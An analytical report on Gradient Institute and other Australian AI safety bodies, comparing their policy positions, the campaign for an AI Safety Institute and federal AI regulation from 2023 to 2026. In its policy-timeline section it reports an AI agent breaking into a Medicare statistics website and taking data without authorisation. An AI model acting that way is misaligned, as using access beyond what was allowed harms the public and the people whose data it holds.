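# Gradient Institute's relations with other Australian AI safety and responsible AI organisations

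## Gradient Institute and the organisations around it

Gradient Institute is a nonprofit research organisation in Sydney that studies how people build, use and govern artificial intelligence, and advises governments and companies on how to do so safely. It is a registered charity with an office on the University of Sydney campus. Its chief executive, Bill Simpson-Young, and its chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano, are co-founders.

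Gradient Institute is small. Its home page, *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit*, lists a team of ten. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, which republishes the charity's official filings, reports revenue of $2.0 million in the 2023 financial year, seven full-time-equivalent staff and 20 volunteers. Revenue in the previous three years was between $2.2 million and $2.5 million, so the organisation was holding steady, at least up to 2023. Its reach is wider than those figures suggest. Gradient Institute's *2025 Impact Report* lists 45 education sessions, four submissions to government and places on 12 advisory boards and working groups in a single year.

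Gradient emphasises its independence. It has no shareholders and sells no AI products, and its staff say they deliberately keep their distance from lobbying. It does take commissions from the federal industry department and grants from Google's philanthropic arm, and its mission includes advocacy for "systems change". This is not unusual for a research charity, but it means that Gradient's independence does not rule out clients or policy positions. Several of the organisations around it are also its funders or co-authors.

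People in this field use two overlapping names for their work. "Responsible AI" usually refers to fairness, privacy and accountability in systems already in use, while "AI safety" more often refers to the dangers of highly capable systems that might escape human control or help someone do mass harm. Andrew Charlton drew much the same distinction in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in 2026 as assistant minister for science and technology. He described chatbots that are unsafe for children and unexplained welfare decisions as near-term risks, and AI agents that act with little oversight or pursue goals their makers never intended as longer-term ones. Gradient started with the near-term risks and now works on both.

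### How Gradient Institute began

Three institutions announced Gradient on 13 December 2018: Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer; the University of Sydney; and Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. CSIRO (2018) described the new body as an independent nonprofit that would research the ethics of AI and turn its findings into open-source tools for business and government. IAG was the lead partner and hoped to be an early user of the tools. Gradient dates its formation to 2019, and it registered as a charity on 19 February that year.

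Both leaders came from the founding partners. As Data61's director of engineering and design, Simpson-Young had run a team of 100 data scientists, engineers and designers, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*. He had also taught a master's course at the University of Sydney for seven years. Caetano was co-founder and chief scientist of Ambiata, IAG's wholly owned data company.

They set out to work on bias. At the launch, Simpson-Young gave the example of recruitment, where a system that learns only from past hiring decisions will tend to mark down groups that employers in that occupation rarely hired. He saw the same problem in retail, telecommunications and financial services. By 2025 Gradient was also researching quite different questions, such as what goes wrong when several AI agents interact, and whether researchers can detect a model's abilities before they show up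 in use. This broader research is a large part of why Gradient now deals with AI safety campaigners and government testing bodies as well as insurers and ethicists.

Descriptions of Data61's role in Gradient Institute differ. In the 2018 announcement, Data61's chief executive, Adrian Turner, called Data61 "a founding partner", and the University of Sydney's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware artificial intelligence* (2018) lists Data61, IAG and the university as partners. *The Gradient Institute* (about May 2020), from MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University (ANU), still described Gradient as jointly funded by all three. Today Gradient names only IAG and the University of Sydney as its "foundation members".

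Neither Gradient nor CSIRO seems to have publicly explained the difference or given a date for any change. The two labels may mean different things, since a partner that contributes money and staff need not be a member of the company, so the present list doesn't establish that Data61 withdrew. The two organisations also continued to work together. Data61 staff reviewed Gradient's 2025 report on the risks of interacting agents, and both organisations took part in international exercises to test AI models.

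The other two founders, IAG and the University of Sydney, still have ties to Gradient. Julie Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch as its chief customer officer, is now a non-executive member of Gradient's board, according to Gradient Institute's *Our Team*. The same page lists an IAG analytics director, academics from the University of Sydney, ANU and UNSW Sydney, and Elizabeth Tydd, who heads a federal regulator as Australian Information Commissioner.

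### The organisations it works beside

The National AI Centre is a government body that encourages businesses to adopt AI and publishes guidance on how to do it responsibly. It began inside CSIRO in 2021. On 1 July 2024 it moved to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. The 2024 federal budget funded the move, setting aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and a new AI advisory body, according to iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024). The government hired Lee Hickin, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, to run the centre, as reported in iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. The centre differs from Gradient mainly in that it publishes official advice, whereas Gradient has helped to write such advice but can't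 issue it.

The advisory body was meant to bring independent advice from civil society, industry and universities into government, but the department confirmed in late 2025 that it would not go ahead, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). Without it, outside experts have mostly had to reach ministers through consultations, commissioned projects and their own contacts. That probably favours organisations that already have a relationship with the department, including Gradient.

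The Australian AI Safety Institute is also part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but its job is technical. Its three goals, listed in the department's *About us*, are to test new AI models, help regulators and agencies respond to emerging harms, and shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. Kate Conroy leads the institute, which has its own specialists, works with CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber and signals intelligence agency), and has memorandums of understanding with leading AI developers. In May 2026 it gained access to the testing methods of its British and Canadian counterparts through formal agreements. The National AI Centre is responsible for turning the institute's findings into guidance that businesses can use.

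Of all these bodies, the institute does the work most like Gradient's technical research, and the two are collaborating on a study of interacting agents. But the government gave the institute $30 million over four years, or about $7.5 million a year, which is nearly four times Gradient's total revenue in 2023. The institute's staff are public servants in a minister's department, so they presumably can't criticise government policy in public the way Gradient's researchers can, though Gradient's researchers risk annoying a client when they do.

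The Human Technology Institute (HTI) is part of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Two UTS professors, Edward Santow and Nicholas Davis, founded it, and Ed Husic, then industry minister, endorsed its approach at its launch in October 2022. Companies provide much of its support. UTS (2022) credited three "advisory partners" with contributing significant money and expertise: the consulting firm KPMG Australia, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian. Its project partners included Microsoft, the state agency Transport for NSW and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation.

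HTI's strength is in law and governance. The programmes UTS lists for it include facial recognition, digital government services, corporate governance of AI, and AI regulation. Gradient's core staff are mostly machine learning researchers and engineers who moved toward policy, while HTI starts from what the law should require and what company directors ought to know. Linda Przhedetsky, an HTI academic, is on Gradient's team page, and Gradient has places on two of HTI's expert reference groups.

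Good Ancestors is an advocacy charity, and the only one of these organisations that mainly works to persuade government to change policy. It works on catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and puts about 80% of its effort into AI safety. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service and was also a senior political adviser. In a fundraising appeal on the donation platform Manifund, Good Ancestors said it adapts research and proposals to Australian conditions, then promotes them through the media, churches, unions and other allies (the "outside game") while its staff brief ministers and officials directly (the "inside game"). According to the appeal, officials sometimes remarked that they had heard similar ideas elsewhere, and Good Ancestors took this as a sign that its outside work was reaching them.

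Much of Good Ancestors' known funding comes from overseas. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended two grants to it totalling $582,000 (presumably US dollars) over two years, and the British government's AI institute paid for its research on novel AI risks. Good Ancestors says it does not want more than half its money to come from any one donor. It also says that charity law and a shortage of large local philanthropists make this sort of work hard to fund in Australia. It has less technical depth than Gradient and fewer ties to the federal government as a client, so it has less to lose by campaigning.

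### Federal AI policy, 2023 to 2026

All of these organisations have had to adapt to a federal policy that, in about two years, moved toward binding rules, then away from them, and then back. In *Australian AI Update* (2026), the law firm White & Case called the latest change a reversal of the government's earlier course.

- June 2023: The industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, and asked the public how government should respond to the risks of AI.
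- September 2024: The government proposed mandatory guardrails, ten binding duties for high-risk AI. It released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, built on ten guardrails that businesses could adopt by choice, at the same time.
- August 2025: The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, called for a pause on the mandatory guardrails. It preferred to rely on existing laws that apply whatever the technology.
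- October 2025: The National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which reduced the ten voluntary guardrails to six practices.
- November 2025: Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute on the 25th, after a campaign in which Gradient and Good Ancestors both took part.
- December 2025: The government released the National AI Plan, which left AI safety mainly to existing laws and to reforms in particular sectors.
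- First half of 2026: The AI Safety Institute started work.
- July 2026: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory Australian standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's own department.
- November 2026: Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and binding safety duties for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable models.

The July announcement was mostly about infrastructure and copyright. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised rules requiring large data centres to pay for their own power supply and use water efficiently, and strong protection for artists whose work AI companies might want for training. PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), covered only data centres and AI training. Neither document included much of the 2024 guardrails.

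Safety duties were added to the list only after an incident. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that holds statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took information from it without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), published in The New Indian Express. The government ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

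The legal reporter Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties that the government plans to include in the standards legislation. AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and report cybersecurity incidents to the government. They would also have to let independent assessors examine their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. These duties would apply only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. The 2024 guardrails covered high-risk AI generally, so a bank or a hospital might have had to comply.

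None of this was law by early December 2026. The government expects to legislate the standards in early 2027, and had not said how large the penalties would be when it announced the regulator. The plan is a considerable change from the approach Charlton defended in his speech to the AI Safety Forum earlier in the year, which left AI safety to existing regulators in their own sectors, with the AI Safety Institute as their technical adviser. The duty to allow independent assessment may create work for technical organisations outside government. Gradient would be an obvious candidate if the legislation allows it to act as an assessor.

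## What Gradient Institute, the Human Technology Institute and Good Ancestors ask of government

Gradient and HTI both sent submissions to the Productivity Commission on 15 September 2025, the month after it published an interim report on data and digital technology. Good Ancestors also made a submission to the inquiry and set out its wider programme in a white paper and in its response to the 2024 guardrails plan.

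All three disagreed with the commission for different reasons. HTI accepted the commission's principles but thought it had drawn the wrong conclusions from them. Gradient thought the principles fail for the most capable AI systems. Good Ancestors wanted new law for the companies that build those systems.

### The Productivity Commission's case

The commission wanted the pause on mandatory guardrails to last until agencies had finished their gap analyses, which identify AI harms that existing law doesn't cover. It said that even then, government should write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

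The argument is strongest on technology neutrality. A law against discrimination in hiring applies whether an employer discriminates with or without software, while a law that names AI may not cover other tools and may soon go out of date. The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), gives the example of a 2024 change to the criminal code that banned sharing sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. AI had made fakes easy to produce, but Parliament could deal with them without regulating AI.

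The commission also worries about the cost of bad rules. It estimates that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's GDP over a decade, though estimates of the gain in multifactor productivity in the studies it reviewed range from 0.5% to 13%. Its main evidence that regulation does harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One study it cites found that technology venture investment fell by 24% relative to the United States, and another found that the number of new apps entering the market halved. The commission acknowledges that most of the evidence is short-term. The privacy law also covers nearly every business, so it is a poor guide to what duties on a few AI developers would cost.

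### Gradient: science before rules

Gradient's reply begins with a substitution. In Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), readers are asked to replace "AI" in the commission's recommendations with a new form of transport. The principles would stay the same, so Gradient infers that the commission is treating all AI as a conventional technology. It gives three reasons why this is a mistake for advanced AI, all drawn from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts:

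- Capabilities change unpredictably. Future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, but a gap analysis works only if the technology stays much the same while officials review and amend the law.
- Advanced AI is general-purpose. People use one model for many tasks, including tasks its developer never expected, so regulators can't manage its risks one use at a time. New uses will also appear after the gap analysis ends.
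- Scientists don't understand well how these models work, and neither do their developers. It is hard to see how existing regulators could reliably assess risks that the developers can't explain.

Gradient concluded that government needed scientific capacity first, and asked for a national body to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks, and to advise on policy. It said the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today".

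Gradient Institute's premises are more convincing than its conclusion. It criticises the commission for assuming that government can safely delay the guardrails while it gathers evidence. But a new research body would also need time to gather evidence, and Gradient doesn't explain why that wait would be safer. It also doesn't say what finding would justify binding rules. The best defence of its position is that officials who don't understand the technology will write bad rules, and that a scientific body would be useful under any policy. This is probably right, but government could set up the body and legislate at the same time.

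Gradient had asked for more two years earlier. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), its response to the industry department's discussion paper of the same name, separated two kinds of risk. "Application risk" comes from a particular use, such as a fraud detector that wrongly blocks a bank's customers. "Development risk" comes from dangerous abilities a model has before anyone uses it.

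For application risk, they recommended that government apply existing law, issue guidance and update the law where AI created new risks. This is close to what the commission proposed in 2025. They opposed sorting AI systems into preset risk tiers, because the same system can have a high risk of discriminating and a low risk of spreading misinformation. A regulator can't tell from a single risk level which controls would help.

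To address development risk, McCalman and colleagues wanted new law to regulate frontier models before they reach the public, as Australia already does with drugs, nuclear technology and genetically modified organisms. Developers would have to show that releasing a model would not endanger public safety. A new expert body would write the rules and might also enforce them. That October, *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023) also called for an international body to set minimum safety standards and certify that each country's rules met them.

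Taken literally, the 2023 proposal set a burden of proof that no developer could have met. As the submission itself explains, failing to find a dangerous ability in a model doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

Gradient's account of the danger hardly changed, and it had never wanted one set of rules for all AI, so "not necessarily" is less of a reversal than it sounds. But the 2025 submission left out the enforceable duty on frontier developers. The submission answered a narrower question, and Gradient may also have judged that ministers wouldn't accept binding rules at that point. It doesn't seem to have explained the difference publicly. Its priorities seem more likely to have changed than its beliefs, but an official who read only the 2025 submission could reasonably have concluded that Gradient was content to wait.

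### HTI: a framework law, argued from present harms

In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) propose a "third way" between the permissive approach of the US federal government and the detailed rules of the EU's AI Act. They agree with the commission that technology-neutral law should be the default. They also want a quick gap analysis limited to the most serious risks, since a review of all Australian law would be enormous and unnecessary.

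They also argue that government already knows about several of the gaps. In 2023 the government accepted most of a long list of privacy reforms. A royal commission into Robodebt, the federal scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions. HTI wants the government to carry out the privacy reforms and create the legal framework urgently.

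The most contentious part is framework legislation for high-risk AI. It would set default definitions and rules that laws for particular sectors could depart from. Developers and the organisations that use AI would have to take reasonable steps to reduce risks. The law would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects, unless they can rebut this.

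HTI supports its case with harms that have already happened. Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years and ended in $2.4 billion of payouts. But Davis and colleagues acknowledge that it used a crude algorithm, not AI. The scheme also broke the law at the time, so it is better evidence for oversight of automated decisions than for an AI statute. Their Dutch example is more relevant because the system used machine learning. It produced false accusations of childcare fraud, which affected 35,000 families and led the government to resign in 2021.

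Davis and colleagues' scam estimate is weak. They suggest that AI could be adding about $500 million a year to scam losses, because Australians lost over $2 billion to scams in 2024 and losses rose by more than 25% in the first four months of 2025. This attributes the whole increase to AI, yet reported losses fell by almost 26% in 2024, when scammers could also use AI. Still, they fairly complain that the commission put a dollar figure on AI's benefits but not on its harms.

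HTI also makes an economic argument, based on research with the e61 Institute, an economics research organisation. Companies often have to invest heavily in data, software and reorganisation before AI pays off, and they can't recover much of this money if the rules change. Unclear law therefore encourages them to wait. HTI and e61 compared permissive, prescriptive and technology-neutral approaches and concluded that the technology-neutral one was best for productivity.

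The comparison gives no obvious support to HTI's proposal for framework legislation, which is the main thing HTI and the commission disagree about. Davis and colleagues describe the winning approach as one that relies on current laws first and departs from them only where they can't deal with a problem. The commission wants much the same.

### Good Ancestors: duties on frontier developers

*Mandatory Guardrails*, Good Ancestors' summary of its 2024 submission, supported the broad direction of the government's plan but objected to applying the same ten guardrails to every AI system, developer and user. The charity expected this to produce too much regulation, too little, or both. For example, a shop with a customer chatbot might do paperwork that makes nobody safer, while a developer whose model could help someone make a weapon might need much stricter duties. Good Ancestors thought a duty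 to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at the leading AI companies.

Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* calls for an Australian AI Act, with flexible rules for defining high-risk systems and a focus on transparency and accountability. A single Act can impose different duties on different companies, so this proposal is compatible with Good Ancestors' objection to uniform guardrails. The paper also asks for an AI safety institute and more specific safety guidance for advanced AI. In the longer term, Good Ancestors wants a global treaty that could cap AI capabilities, a much stronger measure than any in the Gradient or HTI submissions.

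Good Ancestors has also attempted its own gap analysis, a "stress test" in 2025. According to its press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, the test found that existing regulation could address some AI risks if government resourced and coordinated it properly, but that general-purpose AI also had some novel risks that needed new measures. This is a sensible middle position, though an advocacy group's review of its own cause can't replace one by the regulators concerned.

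Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (30 April 2026) linked AI incident reporting to ministers' powers to respond to national security threats. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI was slow to report, came seven weeks later.

### The commission's reply

The government had already dropped the mandatory guardrails when the Productivity Commission finished its final report in December 2025, so the commission had no reason to recommend pausing them. Instead, it named the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as kinds of regulation to consider only as a last resort. Its test for AI-specific rules was slightly looser than in the interim report, which allowed them only if technology-neutral rules weren't feasible. The final report also allows them where neutral rules can't adequately reduce the risk.

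The commission responded directly to HTI, rejecting the idea of developing guardrails alongside a quick gap analysis because officials would then design the guardrails without knowing how they fit with other laws. It also objected that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk planning, and so didn't directly prevent harm. This second objection also applies to HTI's framework law, which would include process duties. HTI has a partial answer to the first objection, since sector laws could depart from the framework law's defaults.

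HTI and the commission ended up closer on privacy. HTI had criticised the interim proposal to let businesses choose an alternative way of complying with the Privacy Act, and had defended an existing proposal to require fair and reasonable handling of personal information. The final report recommends making this a general duty. The commission received more than 700 submissions on its interim report, so the recommendation can't be credited to HTI alone.

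The final report lists Good Ancestors among the participants who disagreed with delaying mandatory rules. The chapter on AI doesn't seem to mention Gradient, and the commission never really addresses Gradient's distinction between advanced AI and other AI. But one of the commission's examples supports Gradient's case. Australia requires vehicle models to meet design rules before anyone can import them, because technology-neutral law wouldn't deal adequately with design defects. Gradient made essentially this argument about frontier models in 2023. If a dangerous ability in a model is like a defect in a car, the commission's test could justify regulating the model.

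### Whether to legislate now

The pace of the gap analyses is the most direct evidence on timing. The government's 2024 budget set aside just under $40 million over five years for AI policy work, including reviews of existing law. By December 2025 the Productivity Commission could name three completed reviews. One, by the medicines and medical devices regulator, found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, which supports the commission's position. But many of its findings called for further review, and three reviews in about a year and a half is slow for a technology that changes this quickly. Courts haven't filled the gaps either. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decision-making, reports almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law.

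HTI had warned that a passive government would end up legislating in response to emergencies, and this is more or less what happened after the Medicare breach. This is the best evidence so far that HTI was right about timing, although one incident can't show that an earlier law would have prevented the breach.

The government has now settled whether to legislate for frontier developers, but not for everyone else. Completed reviews of discrimination, employment and consumer law would show how much a framework law would add. The commission's approach would look sufficient if the reviews found only a few unclear definitions, but HTI's default rule on liability would look much better if they kept finding the same problem with proving who was responsible.

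### Whether to regulate uses or models

This is mostly a disagreement about who can control the risk. An insurer or a hospital can check how a model treats its own customers or patients. It probably can't find out whether the same model would help someone build a weapon, and it couldn't remove that ability even if it found out. The commission would regulate uses, HTI would regulate mainly uses but put some duties on developers, and Good Ancestors concentrates on frontier developers. In 2023, Gradient ​proposed existing law for uses and new law for frontier development, which still seems the clearest way to divide the work.

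The Medicare breach strengthens the case for regulating developers, because rules for banks and hospitals would have done little to constrain OpenAI. Breaking into computer systems is already a crime, as the commission could point out, but it isn't obvious who is criminally responsible when the intruder is a software agent. The commission itself lists unclear liability as a gap that AI can create.

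Good incident records would help settle this. Regulators should concentrate on users if most serious harms came from careless use of otherwise safe models, and on a model's developer if the same failure appeared in unrelated products built on that model. Australia doesn't yet have such records, and the planned reporting duty covers only cybersecurity incidents.

### Which harms come first

HTI focuses most on harms that people already experience, including scams, deepfakes and unfair automated decisions. Good Ancestors prioritises catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Gradient does not rank any harm first in its 2025 submission, but its concern with unpredictable capabilities puts it closer to Good Ancestors than to HTI. The Productivity Commission considers few AI risks wholly new and wants regulators to focus on the additional risk that AI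 creates.

Better data would narrow this disagreement. HTI asked government to commission independent modelling of current harms, which would be useful whichever policy it chose. Past losses are a poor guide to catastrophic risks, so the relevant evidence is what models can do in controlled tests and whether their safeguards hold. Even with both kinds of evidence, people would differ on how to weigh moderate harm that is certain against a small chance of disaster. Government can also work on current harms and catastrophic risks at the same time, since different agencies would do much of the work, but the two would compete mainly for ministers' attention and time in Parliament.

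### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose an Australian home insurer builds a claims assistant on a general-purpose model from an American company. The assistant reads claim forms and photographs and recommends a payout, which staff nearly always approve. After that company updates the model, the assistant starts recommending lower payouts for customers who write in poor English, and nobody notices for six months.

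Insurance, privacy and discrimination law already apply to the insurer, but a breach would be hard to prove. A customer would have to discover the pattern and show what caused it, while the insurer and the developer could each blame the other.

HTI's framework law would help this customer most. The insurer would have had to assess the risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it, probably including retesting after the update. The insurer would also be presumed liable for the low payouts, so the customer wouldn't need to work out which company's software had failed. HTI doesn't say what evidence would rebut the presumption, and insurers would argue about it.

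Under Gradient's 2025 proposal, the insurer would have no new duties at first. The national scientific body might test the model before and after the update and warn the insurance regulator of what had changed. This could catch the fault early for every company that used the model, but only if the body happened to test for it. The 2023 proposal would also have required the developer to show that the model posed no danger to public safety, but underpaid claims wouldn't have counted as such a danger.

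Good Ancestors' approach would place the heavier duties on the developer, which would have to look for and manage foreseeable risks. The insurer's duties would depend on whether its assistant counted as high-risk under the AI Act. This approach would deal with a dangerous model better than HTI's plan would, but it would be worse at dealing with an unfair claims process, because a developer can't foresee every way an insurer will use its product.

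The duties the government announced in November 2026 cover only the developer. Under those duties, an independent assessor might examine the model, but the underpaid customers would still have to rely on existing law.

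## The shared campaign for an AI safety institute, and the forums and open letters

Gradient Institute, HTI and Good Ancestors want different laws, but all three supported a government institute with the technical skill to assess advanced AI. Gradient and Good Ancestors campaigned for one, partly together. Gradient lists four formal submissions since July 2023, to Treasury, the industry department and the Productivity Commission, as well as a paper written with Good Ancestors and a joint presentation to the department in Canberra.

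Gradient's 2025 impact report seems to be the only public source for the paper and the presentation. It doesn't give the paper's title or a date for either, so it is hard to tell what the two organisations proposed together, or whether officials heard the proposal before deciding.

In 2023, McCalman and colleagues set out Gradient Institute's proposal for an expert body that would, among other things, help existing regulators so that they wouldn't each have to hire their own AI specialists. By September 2025, Gradient wanted a national body mainly for fundamental research, including on AI's effects on society.

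In 2024 Good Ancestors took its proposal to a Senate inquiry on AI adoption, calling for an institute that would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on frontier safety and work with its foreign counterparts. In January 2025 the charity made an economic case to Treasury. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed spending $8 million to $50 million a year, on the grounds that Australians would adopt AI faster if they trusted it and that Australian companies could sell AI testing services abroad. It cited forecasts that AI adoption could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. That range is too wide to be much use, but at the proposed cost the institute would only have to speed up adoption slightly to pay for itself.

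### The open letters, 2023 to 2025

Australians for AI Safety began in July 2023 as a website and an open letter to Ed Husic, then industry minister. Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, has been the campaign's spokesperson from the start. Good Ancestors says it "volunteered its support and expertise" to the campaign, which understates its role. It also ran workshops to help people respond to the government's discussion paper, according to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 50 people had attended by the time of the post, and around 70% said they would have been unlikely to make a submission otherwise.

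The signatories of the 2023 letter asked Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks, address them alongside better-known risks, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. They didn't ask for an institute, although the campaign, Australians for AI Safety, complained in its press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, that Australia had yet to propose a national testing lab. The release names one signatory, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, but doesn't give the total number.

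By 2024 an institute was the campaign's main request. More than 40 Australian experts called for one in a joint submission to the Senate inquiry, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*. Sadler testified in August, as did Soroush Pour, who runs the AI testing company Harmony Intelligence. Microsoft, whose witness was Lee Hickin, now head of the National AI Centre, also supported the idea. After the inquiry, independent senator David Pocock recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position.

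The campaign timed its third letter, in March 2025, for the federal election, and asked the next government to create an institute and pass an Australian AI Act. It also published a scorecard of candidates' positions, which it says tens of thousands of people used. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Sadler argued that Australia was the only country yet to meet a commitment made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. On 14 May the campaign sent the letter to Tim Ayres, on his first day as industry minister, and to Andrew Charlton. By then, "hundreds" of experts, public figures and other citizens had signed it, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025).

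Besides Dazeley, the campaign named Terry Flew of the University of Sydney and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord as signatories of the 2025 letter. In its press releases, it didn't name Gradient, HTI or anyone on their staff as a signatory to any of the three letters. But it named only a handful of people each time, so Gradient or HTI may still have signed.

In 2023 the campaigners mostly told the minister that he was ignoring the risk of catastrophe, while in 2025 they told new ministers that people wouldn't use AI they didn't trust. The argument about trust was probably good politics, since the government wanted productivity growth, but the evidence for it is thinner than the campaigners suggested. In a University of Queensland survey, 90% of respondents said they would trust AI more if Australia had a safety institute. That is easy to agree to in a survey, and it doesn't show that anyone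 would use AI more.

### The 2024 forum

The first Australian AI Safety Forum took place at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024. Six people organised it, and between them they covered most of the groups in the campaign:

- Tiberio Caetano and Liam Carroll of Gradient
- Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors
- Kimberlee Weatherall, a University of Sydney law professor who had contributed to Gradient's 2023 submission
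- Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne
- Alexander Saeri, an AI governance researcher who had been a contact for Good Ancestors in 2023 and was later at the University of Queensland and MIT

Much of the forum's support came from parts of the University of Sydney. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) lists other backers, including Gradient itself, the AI safety research group Timaeus, and Open Philanthropy, which has also funded Good Ancestors.

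Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the industry department, opened the event. The first day had talks and panels for everyone, and the second had parallel workshops. Speakers included Marcus Hutter, Seth Lazar and Johanna Weaver of ANU, and several people from overseas, such as Hoda Heidari and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University. The organisers used an interim international scientific report on advanced AI as the common text. Participants discussed alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), safety engineering, risk assessment and how Australia could contribute to international rules, according to *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (Nickels, 2024).

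The forum brought campaigners and officials together a year before the announcement, though it wasn't a lobbying event. One of the invited speakers, Chelle Adamson, was the department's contact for a February 2026 briefing on setting up the institute. This is at most weak evidence that the forum influenced officials, since those who work on AI would be expected at such an event anyway.

### Who can claim credit for the institute

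Ministers announced the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said it "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. Gradient Institute is more careful, acknowledging that many organisations contributed while claiming that it had formally made the case since July 2023 and that the new institute's scope is "closely aligned" with its proposals.

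Gradient's claim about scope mostly holds up. According to ministerial briefings published as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the institute's job is to monitor AI capabilities and risks, test advanced systems and help regulators respond, all of which Gradient had asked for. But the institute is a branch of the department with no statutory powers, so it can't enforce rules as the body Gradient suggested in 2023 might have done. Only one of its four teams does hands-on testing and research, which is less science than Gradient wanted in 2025. Similar institutes already existed abroad by then, so the department could have arrived at much the same design by copying them.

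Officials gave ministers a different reason for the announcement, writing that it would reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other countries on AI safety, as a signatory to the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations and the Paris summit statement. The released parts of that briefing don't mention the letters or Gradient's submissions, but the department redacted a good deal before publishing it. The officials' wording is also weaker than Sadler's, because it refers to a commitment to collaborate rather than a promise to build an institute.

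The Seoul summit can't be the whole explanation, because 18 months passed before the government announced anything. Gradient and Good Ancestors also weren't alone in asking for an institute. Information Age reported that the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had called for one, and the campaign itself credits the Tech Policy Design Institute and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, published her own discussion paper, *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*. With so many supporters, it is unlikely that any one organisation was decisive.

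The campaign asked for an AI safety institute and an AI Act, but got only the institute. Sadler had seen that the institute would be easier to get. In *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist, he argued that an AI Act had merit but might face "a rocky political path", because an American technology industry group had already complained to President Trump about Australia's plans for high-risk AI. An institute carried no such risk. A week after announcing the institute, the government released a National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails.

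Most plausibly, the government's promise at Seoul gave campaigners a commitment to hold ministers to, and ministers who were about to drop the guardrails needed something to show on safety. The campaign probably made the institute more likely or brought it forward. Sadler's claim that the institute wouldn't have happened without the campaign goes further than the public evidence. Gradient's claim is fairer, but Gradient also has an interest in the outcome because the institute commissioned its first publication from Gradient.

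### How the campaigners and researchers received it

Everyone welcomed the announcement, but they wanted different things from the institute. Edward Santow of HTI talked about protecting people from scams, deepfakes and breaches of privacy and consumer rights. He also wanted technical advice for agencies introducing AI, so that government wouldn't repeat Robodebt. His co-director, Nicholas Davis, hoped the institute would give companies practical guidance and draw on the experience of the people faulty AI is most likely to hurt (UTS Human Technology Institute, 2025).

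The University of Queensland researchers wanted the institute to have a narrower focus. In the release from Australians for AI Safety, Saeri said that all of AI's challenges deserve attention, but the institute had to concentrate on frontier risks that could do severe or catastrophic damage. His colleague Michael Noetel pointed out that other parts of government already dealt with current risks and adoption. This is a good argument for specialising, particularly on a small budget. HTI's best reply would be that existing regulators lack the technical staff to deal with current harms, and would get no help from an institute that ignored those harms.

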